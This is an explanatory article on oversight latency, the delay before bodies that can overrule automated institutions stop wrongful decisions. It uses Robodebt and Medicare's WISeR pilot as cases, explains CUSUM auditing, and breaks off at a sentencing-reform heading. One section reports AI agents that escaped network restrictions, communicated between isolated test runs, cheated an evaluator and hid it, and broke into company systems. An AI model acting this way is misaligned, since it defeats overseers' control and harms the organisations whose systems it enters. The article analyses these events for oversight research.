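# Oversight latency in automated institutions

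## Automated decisions and the bodies that can overrule them

Oversight latency is the time between an institution's first wrongful decisions and the point when a body that can overrule the institution stops them. Such delays are as old as public administration, but they do more harm now because software lets an agency or company make far more decisions in a week, while the courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and legislatures that correct those decisions mostly work no faster than before.

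An automated institution is a public or private body whose software makes, or largely shapes, its decisions about people. For example, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's benefits agency matched its payment records against tax data and sent a debt notice wherever the two disagreed. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the scheme produced 20,000 debts a week, compared with 20,000 a year when staff calculated them by hand. Another example is a health insurer that uses an AI model to screen doctors' requests for treatment, a method Medicare's WISeR programme has brought into American public insurance.

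An automated institution need not use sophisticated software. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since the government mostly kept an existing data match and removed the people who used to investigate its results. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that it was not technically an AI system. But a fixed rule with an arithmetical fault can make decisions faster than a court can review them, as easily as a neural network can. Carney's definition of automated decision-making covers only software that effectively replaces a human decision. The term "automated institution" is wider and includes an insurer whose doctors sign whatever the model recommends, because a quick signature does little to slow the process.

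### Who can overrule an automated institution

A corrector is a body with power to overrule the institution. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that someone has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that still changes the outcome. Outside evaluators of the companies that build the most advanced AI fail this test because they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. By the same test, neither a journalist nor an ombudsman who can only recommend is a corrector, though either may shorten the wait for one.

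Powers differ between countries, but the usual pattern, from the fastest corrector to the slowest, looks like this:

| Corrector | One decision | The whole process | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal supervisor | Can reverse it | Can suspend it at once, given the authority | Can change software and internal policy, but not the law |
| Regulator or ombudsman | A regulator sometimes can; an ombudsman recommends | A regulator can suspend it where statute allows | A regulator can set binding standards within its statute |
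| Tribunal | Can reverse and replace it | Usually cannot stop it | Cannot change it |
| Court | Can set it aside | Can declare the method unlawful and order an end to it | Can interpret it, and in some countries strike it down |
| Legislature | Rarely deals with it | Can end the programme or its funding | Can rewrite it, even for the past |

An internal supervisor could in principle halt a process in an afternoon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what the supervisor needs in order to do this: permission to act, the skill to do it, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the task. An intervention that fits the problem must also be available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates people who approve each decision ("in the loop") from those who watch and step in on exceptions ("on the loop") and those who set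 objectives and review totals ("over the loop"). Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and under heavy volume people begin approving decisions without properly reviewing them. Reviewing totals works at high volume but reveals individual harm late, so the supervisor who could act fastest may be among the last to notice it.

Outside the institution, a regulator with a statutory power to suspend automated decisions can probably correct errors fastest. Carney argues that Australia needs one for automated welfare decisions, with enforcement powers and a duty to look for errors without waiting for complaints. Australia had not created one when he wrote.

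Tribunals are cheaper and less formal than courts, and an Australian tribunal can remake a decision on its merits, as if it were the original official. But it hears one case at a time, and few cases reach it. Only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached external review, and the scheme kept running despite some 210 rulings against it. Since 2024, the leaders of Australia's tribunal have been able to refer a systemic fault to the responsible department, which then has three months to report what it has done. Carney welcomes the power but points out that nothing guarantees a department will meet the deadline or fix the fault.

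A court can rule the method itself unlawful, which is how Robodebt ended after more than three years. Courts are not always that slow. Carney recalls a 1977 case over unemployment payments that Australia's High Court settled within months. But courts need a legal error before they can intervene. Carney doubts that, under the law of the time, a lawful scheme with all of Robodebt's other faults would have ended without a change of government.

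Legislatures have the widest powers but are the slowest to act. Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Several bodies often deal with the same error, and they may disagree. For years, Australia's benefits computers misallocated earnings when the fortnight in which someone earned money overlapped two payment fortnights, producing at least 100,000 wrong payments. According to Carney, the ombudsman reported on the problem in 2023. A tribunal panel ruled on it in 2024, and officials fairly promptly suspended recovery of the affected debts. A federal court took a different view of the law in 2025, and parliament passed a retrospective act the same year. The High Court dismissed the last appeal in 2026. Working out the correct payments took much longer than suspending recovery.

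### Control before the fact, oversight after it

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides the supervision of AI systems into control and oversight. Control operates before or during an action, through technical limits or a person who can step in. Oversight either comes after the action or belongs to policy and governance. The two depend on each other, since spotting a fault prevents nothing unless someone can use a control to act on it.

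Prior checks and stop triggers are forms of control. A prior check is a review that someone must finish before a decision takes effect, and a stop trigger is a condition set in advance that automatically suspends the process. Appeals and lawsuits are forms of oversight, and latency is mainly a problem of oversight.

The line between control and oversight depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with human quality control at the end, which a manager can treat either as a machine with a separate overseer or as one system that contains its own control. An insurer faces the same choice. A nurse who reads each AI rejection before the letter goes out exercises control, while a nurse who reads a sample of last month's letters, after patients have received them, carries out oversight.

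Control and oversight fail in different ways. Control fails when harm occurs faster than the controller can react, and a human controller also needs time to understand what is happening. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises this difficulty for programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because people struggle to monitor programs live when they act at superhuman speed and scale, and because a rollback cannot undo an irreversible act. Oversight fails when harm is detected too late or cannot be reversed. Banks tolerate some fraud because they can often catch it in time to reverse the payment. A benefits agency can likewise cancel a debt and return the money, but an insurer cannot give back the months a patient went untreated.

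Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough score for supervision, calculated by multiplying the share of cases it covers by the share of errors it detects in them and the share of those it remedies. If reviewers cover half of all decisions, detect 40 per cent of the errors in them and remedy half of what they detect, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The score doesn't account for time, so it is the same whether a remedy took a week or three years.

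### The stages of oversight latency

Oversight latency, written τ (the Greek letter tau), has three parts. Detection time runs until someone recognises that the errors are systematic. Ruling time runs from that recognition to an order that binds the institution. Compliance time runs from the order to the end of the wrongful decisions. After that comes repair time, the wait until those already harmed get relief, which stays outside τ. An invented case of an insurer whose screening model starts rejecting valid requests shows how the parts add up:

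| Week | Event | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First wrongful rejections | The clock starts |
| 20 | An analyst recognises the pattern | Detection time: 20 weeks |
| 46 | The regulator issues a binding order | Ruling time: 26 weeks |
| 50 | Last wrongful rejection | Compliance time: 4 weeks, so τ = 50 weeks |
| 90 | Last patient receives relief | Repair time: 40 weeks, outside τ |

Detection time does not end with the first complaint or the first successful appeal, because each can look like an isolated error. Ruling time includes every step a complainant must take before reaching someone with power. In Australian social security, the first step is an internal review, for which the department allows itself 49 days but sometimes takes longer. Compliance does not always follow quickly after a finding, and τ keeps growing until it does. Carney describes how the British government received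 adverse findings about the way its Universal Credit benefit treated irregular earnings, but declined to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much.

Repair needs to be timed separately because a correction can be prospective, changing only future decisions, or retroactive, also reopening past ones. An institution can therefore end τ without remedying any of the harm it has already caused.

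Economists have long divided delay in much the same way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman on three delays in correcting a national economy, which come before people recognise the need for action, before they act, and before the action has effects.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes three lags in how governments respond when robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body affect work. Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. It can be long because employment statistics record whether a warehouse worker has a job, but generally miss the change when robots take over half of that worker's tasks. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu does not count a public statement or a preliminary consultation as a substantive response. Distributive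 lag is the delay before support reaches the affected workers or regions.

Observational lag corresponds to detection time, and distributive lag roughly to repair time. Institutional lag matches ruling time less closely, because Liu stops the clock when a regulator opens a formal review, whereas ruling time continues until an order binds the institution, which may be years later. He also warns that a short lag can mislead when reporting covers only a small part of what is happening, and the same is true of τ. A regulator that responds within a month to every error it sees still has a poor record if it sees only one in fifty. Liu's argument is about the future, and he concedes that there is still little direct data on the newest robots, so his lags are better read as a method of timing a response than as evidence that governments have already fallen behind.

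### How this differs from the pacing problem

Much writing on technology and law concerns a related difficulty called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) goes further, treating it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the current example of rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so the threshold may no longer cover the right models.

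Oversight latency can occur even when a good rule exists, because the delay lies in applying it. In the pacing problem, by contrast, the rule is missing or out of date. Carney takes a clear example of oversight latency, involving Australia's employment department, from an ombudsman's report. In April 2022 an amendment made it discretionary, rather than mandatory, to cancel certain jobseekers' payments. The department failed to update its automated system, which led to wrongful decisions after the law had changed. Once officials recognised the problem, they took another ten months to pause the penalties.

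The two problems can also compound each other. If an automated process does damage without breaking any law, a court has nothing to enforce, so the ruling time becomes however long the legislature takes to write a rule.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still uncertain, and hard to change once they are plain and people depend on it. Errors in an automated process follow a similar course. In the first weeks there are few of them and the pattern is hard to see. By the time the pattern is obvious, the errors have already harmed many people.

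### Pace, error and harm

Three quantities besides τ describe the damage. The decision rate, r, is the number of decisions the institution makes per week. The error share, q, is the fraction of them that are wrongful. Accumulated harm, H, is the total harm from wrongful decisions made before correction, whether or not anyone appealed. If the insurer in the timeline handles 1,000 requests a week and wrongly rejects 5 per cent, it harms fifty more people each week until the wrongful rejections stop. H can be large even when each decision does little harm. Carney makes this point about the misallocated earnings, where small fortnightly errors added up to large discrepancies over long periods, and he uses it to argue against rules that treat decisions lightly when little money is at stake.

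A long delay does not prove that much harm occurred. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "control lag", in which AI systems change more often than anyone can assess the changes and respond. They caution that this mismatch alone does not show that safeguards have failed, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, and developers can postpone deployment until a response is ready. Similarly, a process that makes hardly any errors can run for years and do little damage, even if the court that reviews its decisions is slow.

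Correctors differ in force as well as speed. Response strength, b, which engineers call gain, is the fraction of an observed deviation that a corrector tries to remove per unit of time. A forceful response to old information can push a process too far the other way, so a faster or harsher corrector is not always better. For anyone who has to set or judge the speed of an automated process, the practical question is how much goes wrong before anyone stops it, at a given pace and delay, and what would reduce that amount.

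## Measuring the delay from first error to binding order

Measuring oversight latency requires dates for the first wrongful decision, the moment someone recognised a pattern, the order that bound the institution, and the last wrongful decision. Records rarely give these dates directly.

The first wrongful decision usually comes before anyone suspects a problem, so an investigator has to work backwards to date it. The investigator can start with the institution's change log, which shows when staff released new software or altered a rule, and then redo a sample of decisions from before and after each change. If only the later decisions are wrong, the investigator measures the delay from the change. If the fault has been there all along, the investigator measures it from launch.

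Recognition is harder to date, because people inside an institution often see a pattern long before anyone outside does. Detection time ends when the first person sees the pattern, whether or not that person has any power, but it also helps to record when a corrector found out. A long gap between the two dates means the people who knew either kept quiet or could not get anyone to listen, so better statistics would not have helped.

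An order is dated, but the investigator still has to check that it binds the institution, because a recommendation or a ruling in one person's case does not. Decision records are a better source for the date of the last wrongful decision than the announcement of a halt, since letters already in the queue may keep going out for weeks.

An analyst should keep unfinished cases in the data and record each as lasting at least the number of weeks it has run so far. Dropping them makes correctors look faster than they are, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

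### Finding a rise in errors by sampling

The most dependable way to shorten detection time is to audit decisions at random. Each week, reviewers who took no part in the original decisions redo a few of them and mark each one right or wrong. It is hard to tell when bad results indicate a real problem. If 2 per cent of decisions are normally wrong, a weekly sample of ten will contain two or more errors about once every sixty weeks by chance. Auditors who react to every such week will raise false alarms, but waiting for overwhelming proof will delay detection.

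The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") manages this trade-off. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The auditor first fixes two error shares: q₀, the share that counts as normal, and q₁, a higher share worth catching. A running score starts at zero and changes with every audited case:

- After a wrongful decision, the auditor adds ln(q₁/q₀), where ln is the natural logarithm.
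- After a correct decision, the auditor adds ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)), which is a small negative number.
- If the score drops below zero, the auditor resets it to zero.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a fixed threshold. With a normal error share of 2 per cent and a bad share of 10 per cent, each wrongful decision adds 1.61 and each correct one subtracts 0.085, so one error offsets about nineteen correct decisions. The reset keeps years of good results from building up a large negative score, which a new fault would have to cancel before anyone noticed it.

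The threshold depends on how many false alarms the institution will put up with. Let γ (gamma) be the average number of audited cases between false alarms. A threshold of ln(γ) is high enough to keep that average at γ or above. The expected delay, counted in audited cases, is then roughly

ln(γ) / D, where D = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish one error share from the other. It is also the average amount that each audited case adds to the score once errors have risen. The formula therefore divides the total amount the score must rise by its average rise per audited case. This approximation improves as γ grows, and Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large γ, no other test with the same false-alarm rate does appreciably better in the worst case.

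Suppose errors rise from 2 to 10 per cent and γ is 10,000. Then ln(γ) is 9.21, D is 0.0843, and the auditor needs about 109 cases. At ten audits a week, that takes 11 weeks, however many decisions the process makes. By then, a process making 400 decisions a week will have made about 440 wrongful ones, and a process making 20,000 a week will have made about 22,000. Australia's benefits agency opened cases at close to these two weekly rates before and after it automated its debt checks.

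The faster institution would have to audit 500 decisions a week to hold the damage at 440. That is 2.5 per cent of its output, the same fraction that the slower one covers with ten audits. An audit programme with a fixed number of reviewers therefore gets weaker whenever the institution speeds up.

Accepting more false alarms shortens the expected delay only modestly. At ten audits a week, a γ of 10,000 means one false alarm about every nineteen years. Lowering γ to 1,000 means one about every two years, but it reduces the expected delay only from 109 cases to 82, or by less than three weeks. Still, at 20,000 decisions a week, those weeks contain more than 5,000 wrongful decisions, and avoiding them is probably worth an unnecessary investigation every two years.

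Small faults are much harder to detect than large ones, so they can do more harm before anyone notices. If the error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, even a test tuned to that change needs about 1,160 cases to detect it, which takes more than two years at ten cases a week. By then, a process making 20,000 decisions a week would have made about 93,000 wrongful ones, four times as many as under the larger fault.

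The average can hide a fault that affects only some people in the same way. If a model starts rejecting 10 per cent of valid requests for a procedure that accounts for a twentieth of all requests, the overall error share rises only from 2 to 2.4 per cent. Scoring procedures or groups separately will reveal the fault sooner, but each score requires its own set of audited cases.

All these figures are valid only if the reviewers can recognise a wrongful decision. An auditor who checks only whether the software followed its rule will find no errors when the rule itself is unlawful. Auditors must also set q₀ as a standard rather than copy it from the institution's past results, because otherwise a process that has been wrong since its first day will look normal.

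### Why complaints and appeals mislead

Complaints cost little to collect, and institutions often rely on them instead of audits. But the people who complain are not a random sample of the people harmed. To complain, a person has to realise that the decision was wrong, know where to take it, and think the sum is worth the trouble. At Robodebt's rate of one external review for every 2,000 debts, the 22,000 wrongful decisions in the audit example would lead to eleven reviews, quite possibly each heard by a different tribunal member.

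The number of complaints can also change while the error share stays the same. It rises when newspapers cover the subject and falls when the institution makes its complaint form harder to find. People hardly ever complain about errors in their favour.

Success rates on appeal are no easier to interpret. If an insurer rejects 1,000 requests, and twenty patients appeal and fifteen win, the success rate is 75 per cent. But nobody has examined the other 980 rejections, so the share of all 1,000 that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.5 to 99.5 per cent.

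Some harm never becomes a decision that anyone could appeal. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who for years drove two and a half hours each quarter to get an injection for his back pain. In February 2026 he learned on arrival that he now needed approval in advance, so he had to make the trip again. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he has not gone. A count of denials or appeals would not include that missed appointment.

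Complaints are still useful for faults that are obvious to people with the means to protest. A hospital billing office knows within days that a reply is late, and will probably phone about it. But a patient whose insurer wrongly refused a scan may never learn of the mistake. It therefore makes sense to use complaints to decide where to sample more heavily, and the random audit to estimate how many decisions are wrong.

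### OpenAI's agents: seen in May, understood in July

People may see early evidence of a fault without understanding what it means. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe such a case at OpenAI, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They communicated between test runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

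OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This delay of about two months is a clear example of detection time, although the agents were not deciding anyone's benefits or treatment.

The engineers had already seen the traffic but had no explanation for it, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped much. An institution can reduce this kind of delay by giving every unexplained anomaly an owner and a deadline, and by suspending the process if the deadline passes without an answer.

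The case also shows why the date of the first repair is a poor endpoint for measuring the delay. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board. When the tests restarted, the agents built a new board within days.

OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to search about 141,000 transcripts it already held from its own tests. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

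### Robodebt: known early, stopped late

In the Robodebt case, the long delay came after people had identified the fault. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, set out the history in its *Report* (2023).

Before the scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with tax office records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but its staff could investigate only about 20,000. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office generally held a total for a longer period, often the whole year. To find out whether someone owed money, an official therefore had to establish when that person had earned the income, if necessary by asking the employer.

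Robodebt removed most of that work. The department wrote to recipients and asked them to confirm or explain the discrepancy, which for some meant finding payslips several years old. If they didn't respond or couldn't produce the details, the software spread their total earnings evenly over the fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the next six, averaging would give them earnings of A$1,000 in all twenty-six fortnights, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing. The software would then calculate a debt for benefits the person had been fully entitled to. Social security law did not allow the department to treat an average as proof of what someone had actually earned.

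In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The government went ahead with the scheme without changing the law. A first phase started in July 2015, and the online version followed in July 2016. By late 2016 the department was sending over 20,000 notices a week.

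Not all of these notices led to debts, although many accounts, including Carney's, give 20,000 a week as the number of debts. A notice opened a case, and the department said in early 2017 that about one recipient in five cleared up the discrepancy and owed nothing. The later refunds also suggest a lower number. In May 2020 the government promised to repay about 470,000 debts, an average of about 2,000 a week over the whole period from July 2015. At 20,000 a week, the scheme would have produced that many in less than six months. In estimates of the harm from Robodebt, the lower number is appropriate for unlawful debts, and the higher one only for people who received a worrying letter.

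#### Why hundreds of rulings did not stop it

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that an averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. His later work on Robodebt supplies several of the figures used here. Other members reached similar conclusions. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt that relied on averaging. Carney counts about 210 rulings, presumably using different criteria.

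Each of these rulings applied only to the person who had brought the case, because the tribunal remakes only the decision in front of it and sets no binding precedent. The department could therefore recalculate one person's debt as the tribunal directed and keep averaging everyone else's income.

The rulings did not have a wider effect, partly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions in social security cases. Recipients and legal aid lawyers could not easily learn that others had won. The department also accepted each defeat without appealing. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have led to a published decision, and a further appeal to the Federal Court could have produced a precedent. The Commission recommended that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions and that the department set up a system for alerting its senior lawyers to them.

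#### The Ombudsman and the courts

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017, criticising the unclear letters and the poor support for people who received them. But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department, and did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators about the legal position. Ministers and officials cited the report to defend the scheme, so the investigation probably lengthened the delay.

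In August 2018 a private law firm prepared draft advice for the Department of Social Services that averaging had no proper legal basis, and the department left it as a draft. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took the case of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for a judge to rule on. Her lawyers then brought another case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay her alleged debt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt.

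On 19 November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. Eight days later, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid. Formally, the order applied only to Amato, and courts are limited in making orders that cover everyone affected. The government's decision to give up the method, under pressure from a case it expected to lose, ended the scheme for everyone else.

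Repair took even longer. The government announced refunds in May 2020. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after new evidence from the Royal Commission reopened the dispute, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. By then, repair had taken nearly six years, much longer than the online scheme had lasted.

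#### Putting dates on Robodebt

The length of each stage depends on whose knowledge counts as detection. Measured from July 2016 to the tribunal ruling of March 2017, detection took 36 weeks. The government took another 141 weeks to decide to stop averaging. Compliance took almost no time, because the government halted averaging when it made the decision. On these dates, the total delay τ is 177 weeks, four-fifths of which came after a tribunal member had identified the flaw in writing.

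Measuring from the first phase in July 2015 adds a year to the detection time. Detection time falls to zero if the lawyers' 2014 advice counts as recognition, because people inside the government knew of the problem before the first wrongful debt. Under any of these choices, the longest stage was the wait for someone to use the power to stop the scheme.

### WISeR: a pilot still running

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a more recent case that has no end date yet. It is a pilot in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started it on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. Private companies use AI and other software, together with clinicians, to review requests for over a dozen services, including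 spinal injections for pain.

*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how a request for approval can lead to a denied claim. A doctor can ask the WISeR company for approval before treating the patient. If the company declines, the contractor that pays Medicare claims in that region will deny the claim. If the doctor treats the patient without asking first, the same company reviews the claim before payment. Anyone whose claim is denied can use Medicare's ordinary appeals process, which has had serious backlogs. Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of such reviews, but the WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they avert.

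#### The warnings of February and March

The first faults to appear were late or missing answers. CMS's letters to the companies are now public, and Hanson quotes them in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article produced with the help of an AI assistant. On 6 February 2026, CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days. Genzeon had agreed to issue initial decisions within three days, so the oldest cases must have become overdue around 17 January, about three weeks before the warning.

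CMS soon sent other letters. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, was due to open its online portal on 5 January. CMS extended the deadline to 5 February, and on 20 February it demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments because the portal still did not work. A week later it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. On 17 March it told Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, that providers had complained of blank or incomplete letters. It also cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance.

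CMS acted quickly on the late paperwork because it held the contracts, could withhold money, and didn't need a court. Compliance is harder to judge. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. But Hanson cites a hospital association survey of sixteen Washington hospitals, which found that in April approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that by early September CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit.

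Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that in April CMS also postponed two of the services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal decompression procedure, to allow more time for preparation. CMS could make this partial stop on its own authority, and the other services stayed in the pilot.

#### Who knew, and when

CMS knew of these problems in February, but the public did not see its letters until much later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the agency for records in March. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, announced the release of about 1,000 pages on 8 September. EFF campaigns for tighter limits on automated government decisions, and Cohen's severe summary describes widespread delays and denials, disorder in the programme's operation,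 and reports of harm to patients. The trade press read the records similarly, though Muoio (2026), in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*, emphasises delayed approvals, miscommunication and frustrated providers.

On 27 October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published over 800 more pages, including CMS's requests for information from the companies, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. By then, the warning to Genzeon was almost 38 weeks old.

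The date matters because Congress had already voted on the programme. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers were still asking CMS for information in late June. The letters were not yet public when the Senate took up the question in July. A single date for "detection" would hide the fact that the supervising agency detected the late decisions within weeks, while legislators deciding whether to end the programme lacked much of the evidence.

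#### GAO and Congress

A separate dispute concerned whether CMS could start the programme without first submitting it to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it under special procedures. CMS had announced WISeR in a notice on 1 July 2025 without submitting it.

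Four senators questioned this in December 2025, before the programme started. GAO replied on 15 January, which started a 120-day period for its decision, and issued the decision on 12 May, three days before the deadline (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). It had asked the health department for its view on 13 January and received the answer on 20 February. The programme had been running for nearly nineteen weeks when GAO concluded that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it.

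The health department argued that the Act did not apply because the notice was only guidance. GAO had rejected that argument in earlier cases and did so again. CMS had said in the notice that WISeR changed only when a doctor must supply documents, not which documents Medicare requires or what it covers. GAO answered that a new procedure can affect the outcome of a claim even when the criteria stay the same, and that WISeR therefore substantially affected the rights of patients and providers.

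This finding did not suspend the programme. GAO can tell Congress that an agency skipped a step, but Congress has to act on it. A week later, House members introduced *H.J. Res. 187* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a resolution to disapprove WISeR. On 16 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a similar resolution. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines.

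Opposition was broader on funding. LeadingAge's *House Appropriations Committee Votes to End WISeR Model* records that the committee, which Republicans controlled, voted unanimously on 9 June to bar CMS from spending anything on the programme. But the spending bill stalled, and the temporary law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, Hanson reports, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Congress could attach a ban to the next spending bill, but had not done so by November.

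#### CMS's defence, and the missing error share

CMS has a reasonable case that WISeR is not another Robodebt. Parker Poe notes that CMS requires a licensed clinician to make every recommendation against payment, using standard, evidence-based procedures. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, and points out that private Medicare plans already use AI in their reviews. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

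The financial penalty depends on appeals, so it has no effect when a patient doesn't appeal a wrongful refusal. A clinician's signature is a weak check if the clinician spends little time on the file. But these weaknesses don't prove that anyone made a wrongful decision. The letters show that companies missed deadlines and that CMS had doubts about one company's pattern of denials, but not how many patients lost care they needed.

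The first study of the pilot's effects, published by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, cannot settle this either. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises the results for the first six months. Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections in the pilot states fell by about 15 per cent and use of the other targeted services by about 20 per cent, with no significant change in services outside the programme. The data were not restricted to Medicare patients, so the fall among those patients may have been larger. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the researchers could not tell needed care from unneeded care, so the study does not show whether the fall was the reduction in wasteful treatment that CMS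 intended or the loss of needed care that its critics feared.

WISeR's delay therefore has to be measured separately for three kinds of error. Detecting late decisions took about three weeks in New Jersey, and compliance across the six states took months or is still incomplete. The failure to submit the notice began on the day the programme started. Senators had identified it before then, and more than ten months later no binding order had followed. For wrongful medical refusals, measurement may not have started at all, because nobody outside the programme has published an error share. A random audit could provide an estimate. If clinicians with no stake in the savings re-examined ten refusals a week, they would probably have distinguished an error share of 10 per cent from one of 2 per cent before the end of March.

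### Detection or authority?

The cases differ in which stage took longer:

| Fault | Time to recognise it | Time from recognition to a binding stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | About two months | OpenAI could order a stop itself |
| Robodebt's averaging | 36 weeks, or none if the 2014 legal advice counts | 141 weeks |
| WISeR's late decisions | About three weeks in New Jersey | Weeks to a formal demand in Ohio, months to compliance in Washington |
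| WISeR's missing submission to Congress | None: senators raised it before launch | More than ten months, with no order |

Detection seems to be the longer stage when the body that finds the fault can also stop it, as OpenAI could. When the institution defends its method and only another body can stop it, getting a binding order takes longer than detecting the fault. For Robodebt, a perfect audit would have saved at most 36 of the 177 weeks, while a tribunal with power to suspend the method could have saved most of the other 141.

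Four faults are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased because it excludes faults that nobody has found. Any list of known faults will therefore understate detection time. The explanation would be more convincing if it also held for a system whose faults officials had documented early and in public, but whose correctors still took years to act.

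## What sentencing reform shows about slow correction

The United States took decades to correct its sentences for crack cocaine, even though officials documented the fault early and in public. From 1986, federal law punished one gram of crack as severely as a hundred grams of powder cocaine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission criticised the rule in 1995. Congress didn't change it until 2010, and didn't extend the change to people already in prison until 2018.

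People made these decisions without software, but the rule left them little more choice than a program would have had. It set mandatory minimum sentences, which a judge must normally impose once the drug's weight passes a threshold. Norm Brown, charged in 1990, received a life sentence at 24 because of the minimums and his earlier convictions. He told the ABA Journal that the judge had been uncomfortable with the sentence and had hoped the law would change.

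### Crack and powder cocaine, 1986 to 2012

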